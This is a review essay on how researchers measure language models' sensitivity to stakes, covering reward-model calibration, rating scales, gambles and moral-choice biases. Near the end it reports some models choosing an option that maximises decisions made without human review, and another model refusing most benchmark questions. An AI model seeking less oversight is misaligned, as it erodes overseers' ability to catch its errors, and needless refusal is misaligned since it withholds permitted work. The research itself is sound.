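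The results on real text were more mixed. The researchers used MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations for each pair, and tested the reward models on a newer version of RewardBench. Ranking pairs by annotator agreement improved accuracy by 3.0 points over plain Bradley–Terry training. Annotators' stated preference strength added 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant, and response time did not improve accuracy. The paper suggests that annotators' extra tasks, such as writing justifications, obscured the link between response time and preference strength.

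None of the three signals measures how serious a choice is. Agreement among annotators is high when a joke lacks its punchline and lower when a decimal point is misplaced. A conscientious annotator may also slow down when a mistake would be serious, and the response-time method would then treat the preference as weak.

The method's structure is more promising than its signals. One annotator's group can contain both the chest-pain pair and the pirate pair, so the ranking compares differences across prompts, which ordinary preference data never do. According to the paper, a ranking of differences is enough, under reasonable assumptions, to determine values up to a linear transformation. That would provide the common unit needed for trade-offs between prompts.

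### Calibrating to votes

Other researchers leave the grades aside and compare a reward model's judgements with how people vote. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, found that reward models overrate the answers of certain language models. To measure this, they used Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, which turn votes into one number per language model. The ratings of two models imply an expected win rate:

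$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{(\text{Elo}_R-\text{Elo}_O)/400}}$$

For instance, a model with a 100-point lead is expected to win 64% of the time. If the reward model's scores imply a higher rate, CHARM adds a constant $\Delta$ to the scores of every answer from the overrated model $O$, choosing $\Delta$ so that $O$'s average win rate against the reference model $R$ matches the votes. CHARM then uses the corrected scores to relabel a set of answer pairs and trains the reward model on the new labels.

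For Skywork, a widely used reward model, this raised accuracy on chat from 68.7% to 73.9% and left safety almost unchanged. Training on the uncorrected labels had very little effect, so the gain seems to come from the correction. A reward model that started with only a small mismatch did not improve.

CHARM calibrates a reward model to how often one language model beats another, but only on average across prompts. Suppose one model should beat another 60% of the time on both jokes and medical questions. If the reward model predicts 90% for jokes and 30% for medical questions, its average is correct, so CHARM would not adjust it. CHARM also shifts the scores for trivial and serious prompts by the same constant.

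In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues calibrate a weighted set of reward models to the share of annotators who prefer each answer in a pair. If 75% of annotators prefer an answer, models with 75% of the total weight should score it higher. On four datasets, two to four reward models were enough to beat the best possible single model that always picks the majority's answer. That comparison is undemanding because a single Bradley–Terry model can also output 75%. The advantage of several models is that each can represent a coherent minority view, which developers can use to train a separate language model.

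This preserves disagreement but discards preference strength, because only the order of the scores within each reward model counts. A quarter of users who mildly dislike an answer's tone have as much influence as a quarter who would come to harm without its warning.

### When binary labels do better

If grades of preference strength are noisy enough, using them can be worse than recording only which item won. Xu, Zhang and Wang (2025) proved this in *When Less Is More* for a simple way of ranking items. They compared adding up the grades, so that a strong win counts for more than a slight one, with converting every grade to a win or a loss and counting those. With enough comparisons, the binary version makes fewer ranking errors.

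The reason lies in their model of how people assign grades. Let $\gamma$ now be the true difference between two items. It affects which item wins, but once there is a winner, the chance of grade $k$ is

$$P(k \mid \text{win}) = \frac{e^{\psi(k)}}{\sum_j e^{\psi(j)}}$$

The function $\psi$ describes how common each grade is, and $\gamma$ does not appear. The model therefore assumes that a strong win is no more likely when the true difference is large. Under that assumption, grades add only noise, so it is unsurprising that removing them helps.

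HelpSteer2-Preference doesn't fit this assumption, because its strong preferences mostly accompany large differences in rated helpfulness. The other conditions are also far from ordinary preference data. The proof concerns methods that count results, and the simulations compared each pair at least 50 times, whereas most answers in preference data appear in only one comparison. The proof is also about recovering the items' order, not how far apart they are.

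Xu and colleagues also tested real film ratings, which may not fit their model. They took films with at least 200 ratings, compared pairs using 70% of the users' rating differences and predicted the rest. Binary results predicted the held-out preferences significantly better. However, the test counted how many held-out comparisons went the predicted way, which favours a method that counts wins. If 60 viewers slightly prefer one film and 40 greatly prefer the other, the binary method makes the better prediction by this standard, even if the second film gives more enjoyment in total.

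The finding is a good reason to check that grades are informative before using them. It doesn't show that binary labels are enough for choosing between improvements to responses on different prompts, which requires knowing the size of each improvement as well as which response is better.

### Grading the harm instead of the answer

Willingness-to-pay labels, like the grades in this section, mostly capture how much better one answer is than another. Measuring how serious a choice is requires asking annotators a different question. Some safety datasets, including PKU-SafeRLHF, label harmful answers by severity. A reward model trained on these labels could penalize instructions for serious violence more than a crude remark, even if annotators unanimously rejected both.

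Severity labels in safety data still cover only part of the problem. They suit answers with harmful content, such as abuse or help with a crime. The advice to rest, given to a user with a tight chest, is polite, well written and free of such content, but how dangerous it is depends on the user's condition. An annotator who grades only the text may miss that danger. To capture it, the label would have to describe what is likely to happen if the user follows the answer.

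ResponseRank's method could use the judgements suggested earlier, in which annotators say which of two bad answers to different prompts would do more harm. The method needs only the order of the harms, so annotators wouldn't have to score them numerically.

Ranking the chest-pain, cover-letter and joke pairs by preference strength would still leave the size of each pair's gap unknown, since gaps of 3, 2 and 1 fit the ranking as well as gaps of 10,000, 100 and 1. Only a large and varied set of pairs could narrow down the sizes.

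## How to measure a model's sensitivity to stakes

To find out whether training has distorted a model's sense of stakes, researchers need to take the same measurement before and after training. They can ask the model for ratings, offer it gambles, compare its behaviour in matched cases or fit utilities to its forced choices. These methods can give different results for the same model.

### Ratings and the exponent of a power curve

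Suppose a model rates how bad an accident is from 0 to 100, and only the number of people harmed changes.

| People harmed | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 40 | 50 | 63 | 79 |

The power function from the research on human insensitivity, $\psi = k\,\phi^{\beta}$, fits these ratings well. On logarithmic axes it becomes a straight line with slope $\beta$:

$$\beta = \frac{\log_{10} 79 - \log_{10} 40}{\log_{10} 1000 - \log_{10} 1} = \frac{0.296}{3} \approx 0.1$$

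Each tenfold increase in harm raises the rating by about 26%, which corresponds to a power-law exponent of about 0.1. With an exponent of 1, ratings would grow in proportion to the harm, and with an exponent of 0 they wouldn't grow at all.

Much of the apparent severe insensitivity in a value of 0.1 comes from the scale. The model gave 40 to an accident that harms one person, so it can give at most 100 to one that harms 1,000, and its exponent can't exceed 0.13. A proportional rating would be 40,000. A model given the whole range in advance could start lower, but whole numbers from 1 to 100 still allow an exponent of at most 0.67 over a thousandfold range. The exponent also depends on where the scale's zero is. If the model rated every accident 30 points lower, the differences between its ratings would stay the same, but the exponent would rise to 0.23.

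A trade-off question avoids the ceiling of a rating scale because its answer can be any number. For example, one could ask how many separate accidents that each harm 10 people would be as bad as one that harms 1,000. The proportional answer is 100, whereas the ratings of 50 and 79, read as amounts of badness, imply about 1.6. If the model answers 100, the scale probably caused the flat curve, but the model may also have just divided 1,000 by 10. A better question would compare different kinds of harm, such as sprained wrists and a lost hand, so that the model can't get the answer by dividing the numbers in the question.

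Other features of the scale also matter. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (Jo, Kim and Hee, 2026), five models scored texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 scales. Changing one feature, such as the number of points or the use of negative numbers, moved scores by about a tenth of the scale on average and moved roughly 20% of texts between the low, middle and high categories. Detailed scoring criteria didn't help. In the accident example, shifting the first and last ratings by 10 points in opposite directions gives exponents from 0.05 to 0.16.

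Of the three, toxicity was the most sensitive to the scale, and it was the only one that runs from none to a lot instead of between two opposites. Harm also runs from none to a lot, so it seems wise to follow Jo and colleagues in using a scale with no negative numbers, where the lowest point means none.

Ratings also depend on what else is in the prompt. Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, asked models how it would feel to win or lose various sums. For two models, the exponent relating ratings to sums rose from about 0.2 or less when each prompt contained one sum to 0.87 or more when all the sums appeared in one list. They point out that a list may itself lead a model to spread its ratings out.

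### Gambles at growing sums

The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure amount that someone values exactly as much as the gamble. The risk premium is the gamble's average payout minus that amount. For a coin toss that pays $G$ or nothing,

$$U(CE) = \tfrac{1}{2}U(G) + \tfrac{1}{2}U(0), \qquad \text{premium} = \tfrac{1}{2}G - CE$$

where $U$ is the utility of a sum of money. A researcher can find the certainty equivalent by offering the gamble against a series of sure amounts and noting where the choices switch. Repeating this with larger prizes shows whether caution grows with the stakes.

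The right amount of caution depends on the person. Take someone with £50,000 in savings whose utility is the logarithm of their total wealth.

| Prize on the coin toss | Average payout | Certainty equivalent | Premium as a share of the payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20 | £10 | £10.00 | 0.01% |
| £2,000 | £1,000 | £990 | 1% |
| £200,000 | £100,000 | £61,803 | 38% |

This person becomes much more cautious as the prize grows, even though their utility function stays the same. Another common assumption, that utility grows as the 0.88th power of the prize, gives a premium of 9% whatever the size of the prize. A constant percentage therefore doesn't prove that a model ignores stakes. A model has no savings of its own, so the prompt has to specify whose money is at risk and how much that person has.

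Gambles avoid the ceiling of a rating scale, but a model's choices between a gamble and a sure amount depend on its attitude to risk as well as its sense of stakes. The method also requires the model to switch from one option to the other as their relative value changes. In a choice task by Marks and Vollberg, GPT-4o mini took the gamble 54% of the time when it was worse on average than the sure amount and 57% of the time when the two were equal. Choices like these don't reveal a certainty equivalent, which is the sure amount the model values as much as the gamble.

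### Matched cases

A more direct method is to write two versions of a case that differ only in their stakes, run each many times and compare what the model does. If $c$ is the share of runs in which the model takes some precaution, the measure is

$$\Delta = c_{\text{high}} - c_{\text{low}}$$

Suppose a user tells a model to delete a folder. In one version the folder holds temporary test files, and in the other it holds a clinic's only copy of its patient records. If the model asks for confirmation in 20% of runs with the test files and 90% of runs with the patient records, the gap is 70 percentage points.

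This measures action instead of opinion, but the model may be reacting to the word "patient" and not to the possible loss. Two more versions would help separate these explanations. In one, the folder holds invented patient records that a developer made for a demonstration and can recreate in seconds. In the other, the folder is named "misc" but holds a firm's only payroll database. A model that tracks stakes would delete the invented records without asking, but ask before deleting "misc".

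A gap of zero is ambiguous, because the model may ask every time or never. If a model already asks in 95% of low-stakes runs, the gap can be at most 5 points. Researchers therefore need to report both shares as well as the gap.

### Utilities fitted to forced choices

The fourth measure starts from choices between pairs of outcomes. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot". A model saw two at a time, in both orders, and had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers then fitted a Thurstonian model, which gives each outcome an average utility $\mu$ and a variance $\sigma^2$:

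$$P(\text{choose } x \text{ over } y) = \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve, which plays much the same role as the logistic curve in the Bradley–Terry model. As in that model, the distances between outcomes are estimated from how consistently the chooser picks one over another. If a model always prefers saving 1,000 lives to 100 and always prefers 100 to 10, those choices show the order of the outcomes but reveal little about the distances between them.

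Mazeika and colleagues found some evidence that the distances mean more than that. When they also asked models about lotteries, the utility of a lottery in larger models was close to the average utility of its possible outcomes.

To compare goods in different quantities, they fitted the curve $U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X$ to the utility of $N$ units of good $X$. An exchange rate is the number of units of one good that equal one unit of another. When two goods have the same slope $a$, one unit of $X$ is worth

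$$e^{(b_X - b_Y)/a}$$

units of $Y$. Suppose $X$'s curve lies half a point above $Y$'s. With a slope of 1, one unit of $X$ is worth 1.6 units of $Y$. With a slope of 0.2, it is worth 12. A model that responds weakly to numbers will therefore produce extreme exchange rates from small differences in utility. This matters for the paper's best-known figure, that GPT-4o would trade about 10 lives in the United States for one in Japan. Such a ratio can reflect a flat response to the number of lives as well as a strong preference between countries.

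### Order and wording

Changes in wording that should make no difference can change a model's answers. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with 285 people on 22 dilemmas. In the moral dilemmas, the models showed a stronger omission bias, a preference for doing nothing, than people did. A second study, with 474 people, found that most models, unlike people, also leaned towards answering "no", so rewording a question could reverse their advice. 404 Media gives the example of someone on an important call whose roommate has a serious problem. A model with this bias would answer "no" whether it was asked about leaving the call to help or about staying on it.

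Either bias can look like a sense of stakes. Answering "no" sounds prudent when a user asks whether to take another dose of a painkiller, but it could be fatal when a user with a tight chest asks whether to call an ambulance.

Cheung and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning for chatbots probably causes both biases. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the chat version of Llama 3.1 had both biases, while the base model and a version tuned on psychology experiments had neither. But chat tuning changes many things at once, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of mixed-stakes data.

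A reply by Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, argues that a yes–no question mixes up the verdict, the word that expresses it and the option printed first. The remedy starts with asking each question both ways. Let $p_1$ be how often the model endorses an action when endorsing it means saying "yes", and $p_2$ how often it does so when endorsing it means saying "no". Then

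$$\text{stance} = p_1 + p_2 - 1, \qquad \text{bias} = p_1 - p_2$$

Suppose a model says "yes" to "Do you approve?" 30% of the time and "no" to "Do you oppose?" 90% of the time. The first result alone suggests opposition, and the second alone suggests strong support. Together they give a mildly favourable stance of 0.2 and a bias of −0.6.

Huang tested ten models on 20 dilemmas in about 1.35 million trials, varying the wording, order and labels separately. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest bias, at −0.91 on a scale from −1 to 1. Its tendency to choose the word "no" accounted for −0.70 of this, and its tendency to choose the option printed last accounted for −0.21.

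Order and wording explain the largest biases, but not all of them. GPT-5.6 Luna showed almost no bias in the ordinary reworded test (−0.08), but with neutral labels such as A and B, it tended to affirm whatever the question proposed (0.42). The biases were strongest in dilemmas where a model was nearly undecided, so a test made up only of clear-cut cases would miss them.

Letting models answer in their own words avoided much of the problem. Two other models classified the answers and agreed on 99.3% of them, and the results correlated at 0.87 with the models' graded ratings. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, also found that just relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)" changed answers.

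### One prompt on one day

Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, asked two models 1,000 times each whether to pull the lever in the trolley problem, killing one person to save several. GPT-4o answered yes 41.5% of the time, and o1-mini, a reasoning model, did so 99.2% of the time. The researchers concluded that reasoning makes models more utilitarian.

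Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the test with several wordings. GPT-4o said yes to "Should I pull the lever?" 14% of the time and to "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" 99% of the time. On the original prompt, 69% of its answers were refusals or took no clear side. Himmelreich attributes the low yes rate to safety refusals triggered by the request for advice. But the request for advice can't be the whole cause, because the yes rate also rose to 100% when the prompt still asked for advice but described the scenario instead of just naming it.

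The same GPT-4o version had also answered yes to the original prompt 30% of the time nine days earlier. A researcher who ran the high-stakes version of a test on the earlier date and the low-stakes version on the later one could have reported a 16-point gap that was unrelated to stakes.

### Options that don't exclude each other

The template that Mazeika and colleagues used presents two "observations about the state of the world" and asks which implied state the model would prefer, without stating that choosing one rules out the other. If the options are that a hospital cures ten patients and that a town gets a new library, a model can pick the cures without giving up the library. Its choice may only mean that the cures are better news. A report that 1,000 people survived an accident may also imply a worse accident than a report that ten did. A prompt meant to measure a trade-off should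 state that exactly one of the two outcomes will occur and what will happen if the other doesn't occur.

Forcing an answer can also hide indifference. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends", and they did so in 48.2% to 100% of questions about stated preferences, depending on the model. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) repeated the comparison of lives in different countries with GPT-4o, which ranked the lives when it had no neutral option but valued them equally when it had one.

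Neutral answers can also mislead, since a model may say "equal" because it has learned that ranking nationalities is offensive. Forced choices can reveal indifference too, which shows up as an even split over many trials. But if the model's choices barely change with the numbers involved, a slight departure from an even split can still produce a large estimated exchange rate.

### From stated utilities to behaviour

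Even consistent choices may not predict what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. Each prompt had two versions, which differed only in whether the sponsor would fund an outcome the model ranked high or one it ranked low if the entry won. Three other models judged which entry was better without seeing the prize.

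The researchers ran further comparisons to check that the quality of the work could change at all.

| Difference between the prompts | How often the first kind of entry won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urgent appeal for effort or none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome or none | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance, but the others show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges noticed. A harmful prize lowered quality, so the models did not ignore the sentence about the sponsor.

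It is less clear that the models *should* have tried harder for the prizes they ranked high. A good translator works just as carefully whichever charity benefits. The stakes in these prompts also came from prizes attached to the task, whereas in the chest-pain message the answer affects the outcome. The experiment does show that fitted utilities predict effort poorly.

In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) found a closer link between preferences and some kinds of behaviour. They ranked 72 entities by the preferences of five models, then asked the models which of two entities a user should donate to. The preference scores correlated with the advice at 0.94 to 0.98. The models also refused more often when the question involved entities they ranked low.

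When a correct answer to a reading question would earn money for an entity, two models were slightly more accurate for entities they preferred, one leaned the other way, and two showed no clear pattern. Longer tasks that required tools showed no effect. Stated preferences predicted the models' advice about the same entities well, but asking for such advice is close to asking another preference question. A separate test is needed to measure whether a model checks a dose or asks before deleting a file.

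### A checklist for a sound test

A test needs a standard for the correct response before anyone sees the results. *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) set one in advance, using 100 ladders of seven statements in which one valuable property grows stronger at each step. Every step was compared with 30 fixed alternatives. For each pairing of a ladder with an alternative, a model passed if its probability of choosing the ladder's statement never fell from one step to the next.

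On average, models passed 59.5% of the time, although they ordered the steps correctly in 97.3% of direct comparisons. But a model that doesn't respond to the steps at all also passes. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, at 80.1%, and its average curve was notably flat. The standard therefore has to cover how much a model's response changes as well as the direction of the change.

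More change isn't always better, either. Take the earlier pair of prompts about the same drug, from a nurse with one patient and a pharmacist writing a protocol for 10,000. A sound test would follow these steps:

1. Write down the correct response to each version in advance, with an upper limit on caution as well as a lower one. Both users should get the same dose, and the pharmacist should also get advice to have a colleague check the protocol. Refusing to help the pharmacist would be a bigger change but a worse answer.
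2. Include pairs in which nothing important should change. A warning against mixing bleach with vinegar belongs in the answer whether the user is cleaning one bathroom or a whole hotel.
3. Vary the stakes and the solemnity of the wording separately.
4. For choices, state that only one option will happen, say who bears the consequences, and repeat some questions with a neutral option.
5. For ratings, try a second scale and a trade-off question with no upper limit.
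6. Swap the order, the labels and the "yes" and "no" wording, use several paraphrases, and let the model answer some questions in its own words.
7. Run the high-stakes and low-stakes versions alternately over the same period, and count refusals and evasive answers separately.
8. Add a change that ought to affect the behaviour, such as an explicit instruction to double-check the dose. If even that has no effect, the test can't detect a response to stakes.
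9. Report what the model did in each version as well as the gap, and measure its actions as well as its stated judgements.

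## How models choose when money, lives and other quantities grow

When a model rates sums of money one at a time, the size of the sum affects the rating surprisingly little. But the same model usually picks the gamble that pays more on average when it chooses between gambles over those sums. Both results come from one 2026 experiment, and later work on larger stakes helps reconcile them.

### Ratings of 20 pence and £12

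Marks and Vollberg told each model that it would pick one of two shapes at random, with a 50% chance of winning or losing a stated sum. The model rated how it would feel about that outcome, from −50 (very unhappy) to +50 (very happy). The sums ran from £0.20 to £12, each in a separate prompt, and every model did the task 30 times.

In all nine post-trained models, ratings rose far more slowly than the amounts being rated. The exponents of their fitted curves were between 0.01 and 0.37. A standard estimate for people is 0.88, though it comes from choices rather than ratings. GPT-4o mini had the flattest curve, which puts a win of 20 pence at about 46 out of 50 and leaves almost no room to rate £12 higher. Claude Sonnet 4.5's curve rises only from about 24 to 27, so the upper limit of the scale can't explain why it is so flat.

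A flat curve may be reasonable here, since neither 20 pence nor £12 matters much to most adults. But in that case the model should rate both near zero. If it rates 20 pence halfway to "very happy", it has only half its scale left for more important outcomes.

Two of the models also rated the sums in two other settings. In one, each prompt repeated the model's own earlier ratings. In the other, a single prompt listed all the sums together. The fitted curves for wins give these ratings:

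| Setting | Kimi K2.5, £0.20 | Kimi K2.5, £12 | GPT-5 nano, £0.20 | GPT-5 nano, £12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each sum alone | 13 | 30 | 21 | 40 |
| With earlier ratings in view | 4 | 44 | 12 | 48 |
| All sums in one list | 1 | 50 | 0.3 | 18 |

With the list, the exponents rose to between 0.87 and 0.98, so the ratings were almost proportional to the sums. In 25 of its 30 runs, GPT-5 nano returned the sum itself as the rating, so £12 got a 12. Kimi K2.5 scaled the sums so that the largest win got the top rating. Both are sensible ways to fill in a list of numbers, but neither requires judging how much the money is worth.

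The setting with earlier ratings is better evidence, because the model still answers one question at a time. The exponents there rose from 0.16–0.20 to 0.34–0.56, although the curves from individual runs ranged from nearly straight to step-like. A second study, on share price moves of 0.2% to 12%, showed the same progression in both models.

The flattening therefore depends a good deal on how the question is asked. If the model had a fixed internal value for £12, it would not rate it 30 in one prompt and 50 in another. Developers who ask a model to rate the importance of prompts in preference data one by one will probably get compressed ratings, even if the model could separate the same prompts well in a list.

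### A base model that was already flat

Marks and Vollberg also got ratings from a base model, Llama 3.1 405B, by having it complete a sentence about how it would feel. Its exponent was about 0.07, so its ratings changed less with the amount than those of most of the post-trained models. Preference training can't have caused this, because the base model had none. It could have learned from ordinary text to describe any win as pleasant and any loss as unpleasant, without much regard to the amount.

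This is a single model, and the provider withdrew it before the main experiment, so its ratings come from an earlier version of the prompt that didn't state the 50% chance. The most closely related post-trained model in the study, Llama 3.1 70B, was somewhat less flat, at 0.24 for wins and 0.15 for losses, but it is much smaller. Testing whether post-training adds to the flattening or reduces it would require giving the same prompts to the base and post-trained versions of one model.

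In their ratings, eight of the nine post-trained models also treated wins as more intense than equal losses, whereas people usually weigh a loss more heavily than an equal gain when they choose. Gemini 3 Flash rated wins of £6 to £12 at nearly the maximum of +50 and losses of the same size at about −26. This bias mostly disappeared once a model could compare sums, and it hardly showed in choices, but it would be worrying if it carried over to serious prompts, which are mostly about avoiding harm. The base model had it too, and Marks and Vollberg suggest that models may pick it up from the positive slant of human language.

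### The same sums as gambles

If the isolated ratings measured how much a model values money, its choices would be absurdly cautious. GPT-5 nano's exponent for wins was 0.16. Someone whose utility followed that curve would value a coin toss for £12 or nothing at only

$$£12 \times 0.5^{1/0.16} \approx £0.16$$

and would give up the toss for a guaranteed 20 pence. GPT-5 nano did nothing of the kind. It took the gamble in 99.9% of trials where the gamble paid more on average, and in 0.2% of trials where it paid less. Four other models took the better gamble 94% to 99% of the time and the worse one 3% to 10% of the time. When the two options were equal on average, most models preferred the sure sum, which is a mild form of caution.

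Marks and Vollberg tried to predict each model's choices from its own ratings. For GPT-5 nano, the ratings predicted 82% of choices correctly, while the best formula based on money predicted 95%. The ratings did better than the best such formula only when Kimi K2.5 could see its earlier ratings as it chose, and formulas fitted separately to each run's monetary choices did better still.

They argue that the mismatch arises because a choice always involves a comparison, whereas an isolated rating doesn't. If so, choices should be compared with ratings of items in a list, and since those two roughly agree, much of the conflict disappears. It is still unclear whether a model that follows the average payout has weighed the stakes or only done the arithmetic.

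### From $10 to $10 million

Twelve pounds is a poor test of high stakes. In *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (2026), Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues at the research organisation Rethink Priorities offered models a coin toss that paid either half or one and a half times its average, and raised that average from $10 to $10 million. For each toss, they tried 41 sure amounts, 50 times each, to find where the model switched between the toss and the sure amount.

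The table gives the risk premium as a share of the average payout. For comparison, the last row shows the premium for the person from the earlier example whose utility is the logarithm of total wealth, assuming $50,000 in savings.

| | Average of $10 | Average of $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero |
| Llama 4 Maverick | within 4% of zero | within 4% of zero |
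| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | about 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | about 5% | about 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | about 10% | about 24% |
| Person with $50,000 | 0% | 13% |

The four frontier models all grew more cautious as the sums rose, which makes sense for anyone with ordinary savings. At the largest sums, Opus 5 and Gemini end up close to the person in the table's last row. Their caution at the smallest sums is harder to defend, because there is little reason to pay 5% to avoid a gamble over $10. Sonnet's 24% would suit a more cautious person. The prompt specified that the model would win the money itself, but not how much it already had, so no premium in the table is simply wrong.

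The prompt stated the gamble's average payout, so when a frontier model turned down a better-paying gamble at $10 million, it wasn't because it had failed to work out the average. Stating the average may also have made the two open models look steadier than they are. In Marks and Vollberg's experiment, where the prompt didn't give the average, Llama 4 Maverick took the gamble 32% of the time when it was the better option and 23% of the time when it was the worse one. In a separate set of gambles by Mikaelson and colleagues, with average payouts from $4 to $200, Llama 4 Maverick became more cautious as the sums and the spread grew. Qwen3 8B took every sure amount on offer when the gamble could pay nothing. The two open models may appear indifferent to stakes only when the question is asked in one way.

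Mikaelson and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference between the models and don't choose between them. Frontier models may reproduce a human pattern from their training text, since people in experiments with real money also become more cautious as the payoffs rise. Or post-training may have taught them to be more cautious when the consequences are larger. The second explanation would be evidence against the worry about mixed-stakes data, because it would mean that post-training can make a model more sensitive to stakes. But the two groups of models also differ in size and age, and the experiment included no base model.

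### Who benefits, and what follows

In another experiment, Mikaelson and colleagues used abstract tokens as payoffs and varied who would receive them. The gamble paid 20 tokens or none, and the sure amounts were whole numbers, so a model that chooses by average payoff switches from the gamble to the sure amount at about 9.5 tokens.

| Switching point, in tokens | For the model itself | For a human | For another AI |
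|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |

Five of the nine models distinguished between recipients, and all five were at least as cautious for a human as for any other recipient.

The researchers then attached consequences to the tokens. More tokens meant more computing power for the AI that received them, or stronger steering of its future answers towards helpful behaviour. For a human, each token was worth $10. Eight of the nine models, all except GPT-5.6 Sol, responded to at least one of these consequences. Of 42 usable comparisons, 20 showed a reliable change, and 18 of those changes were towards caution.

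A model that becomes more cautious isn't necessarily responding well to the stakes. With money attached, Opus 5 would accept about $79 for a human instead of a coin toss for $200 or nothing. The person with $50,000 in savings would want $99.90 to give up the same toss. The money also barely changed Opus 5's answer, which was already cautious when the human's tokens had no stated value, so mentioning a person affected its choice more than saying what the person stood to gain. Gemini behaved more like a model that responds to what is at stake, since it became noticeably more cautious once a human's tokens stood for money.

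In some scenarios, the prompt included a consequence of falling below a certain limit, such as a bridge closing or regulators seizing a bank. Rewording these prompts moved the switching point by only 0.01 to 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the bad outcome was just a smaller quantity, such as less revenue or fewer trips, rewording moved it by 0.15 to 0.24. Before any rewording, both kinds of scenario had moved models equally far from the average.

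Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively suggest that a stated limit gives a model a rule never to risk crossing it. This is reassuring when the limit protects something vital and the safe option means giving up little. But the rule depends on whether there is a consequence, not on how large it is, so a model might give up as much to keep a footbridge open for a day as to keep a bank solvent. Only three matched cases support the finding, and they didn't vary the severity of the consequence.

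### Arithmetic or judgement

Newer models follow the average more closely than older ones. For the gamble on 20 tokens, the switching point of OpenAI's full-size models rose from 7.57 with GPT-4.1 to 9.29 with GPT-5.1 and 9.49 with GPT-5.6. The older models came closest to the average when one prompt listed all the sure amounts, or when they wrote out their reasoning first. Both make the calculation easier, much as Marks and Vollberg's list made it easier to give proportional ratings.

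Mikaelson and colleagues also wrote 13 realistic scenarios about subjects such as crops, medicine and pensions. Older models mostly worked out the averages correctly here too, but chose based on the story instead. Newer models tended to go straight to the numbers. Among answers that followed the average, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. These findings come from the models' written explanations, which may not reflect how they decided.

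One scenario shows what this can miss. An AI system must choose between two sets of rules for its own oversight. The first lets it make 34 of every 100 decisions without human review. The second is a gamble between 80 and 10, with the low figure resulting from errors that trigger a safety review. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol calculated an average of 45 and took the gamble. They tried to maximise unreviewed decisions, although nothing in the prompt indicated that more was better. In a version where the sure option was only 14, Opus 5 calculated the same average but declined the gamble, on the grounds that oversight catches its errors.

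Opus 5 was the exception among the frontier models, with strong caution in six of the 13 scenarios. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol were strongly cautious in only one, where a pension fund for teachers faced a coin toss between high and low returns. The average return might be misleading in that case, since a shortfall may hurt retired teachers more than a surplus of the same size helps them. A newer model, Opus 5.5, refused so many questions that the researchers left it out of the analysis. It refused the oversight question 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option did, a difference that the stakes can hardly explain.

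Each of the two results from the small sums is misleading on its own. Ratings of single outcomes make models look less sensitive than they are, because a model has nothing to compare each outcome with. Marks and Vollberg also didn't repeat the task on a scale without limits, so nobody knows how much of the curve the scale itself produced. Choices between gambles probably make models look more sensitive than they are, because the prompt supplies the quantities and a model only needs to multiply them. A user with a tight chest doesn't supply a list of other emergencies or a table of outcomes. To respond well, the model has to work out how bad the worst case is, and none of these gambles tests that.

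### When only the scale of the numbers changes

A model can also react strongly to a number without tracking anything the number stands for. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had models play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against copies of themselves. Each player got a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 0 and the other player got 10. The researchers multiplied all the penalties by factors from 0.01 to 1,000 and ran 10,000 games in five languages.

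All five models changed their behaviour when every penalty was multiplied by the same number. Game theory predicts no change for a player who cares only about the penalties, because defecting saves the same share of the penalty at every scale.

| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
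| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

The pattern doesn't look like sensitivity to stakes, in which the models would treat larger numbers as graver punishments. People's cooperation does sometimes change when more money is involved, but most of the change in the models happened at or below the original penalties, with no consistent trend between those and penalties a thousand times larger. The models also moved in different directions. Grok mostly defected at the smallest penalties and cooperated at the larger ones, while Qwen became slightly less cooperative as the numbers grew.

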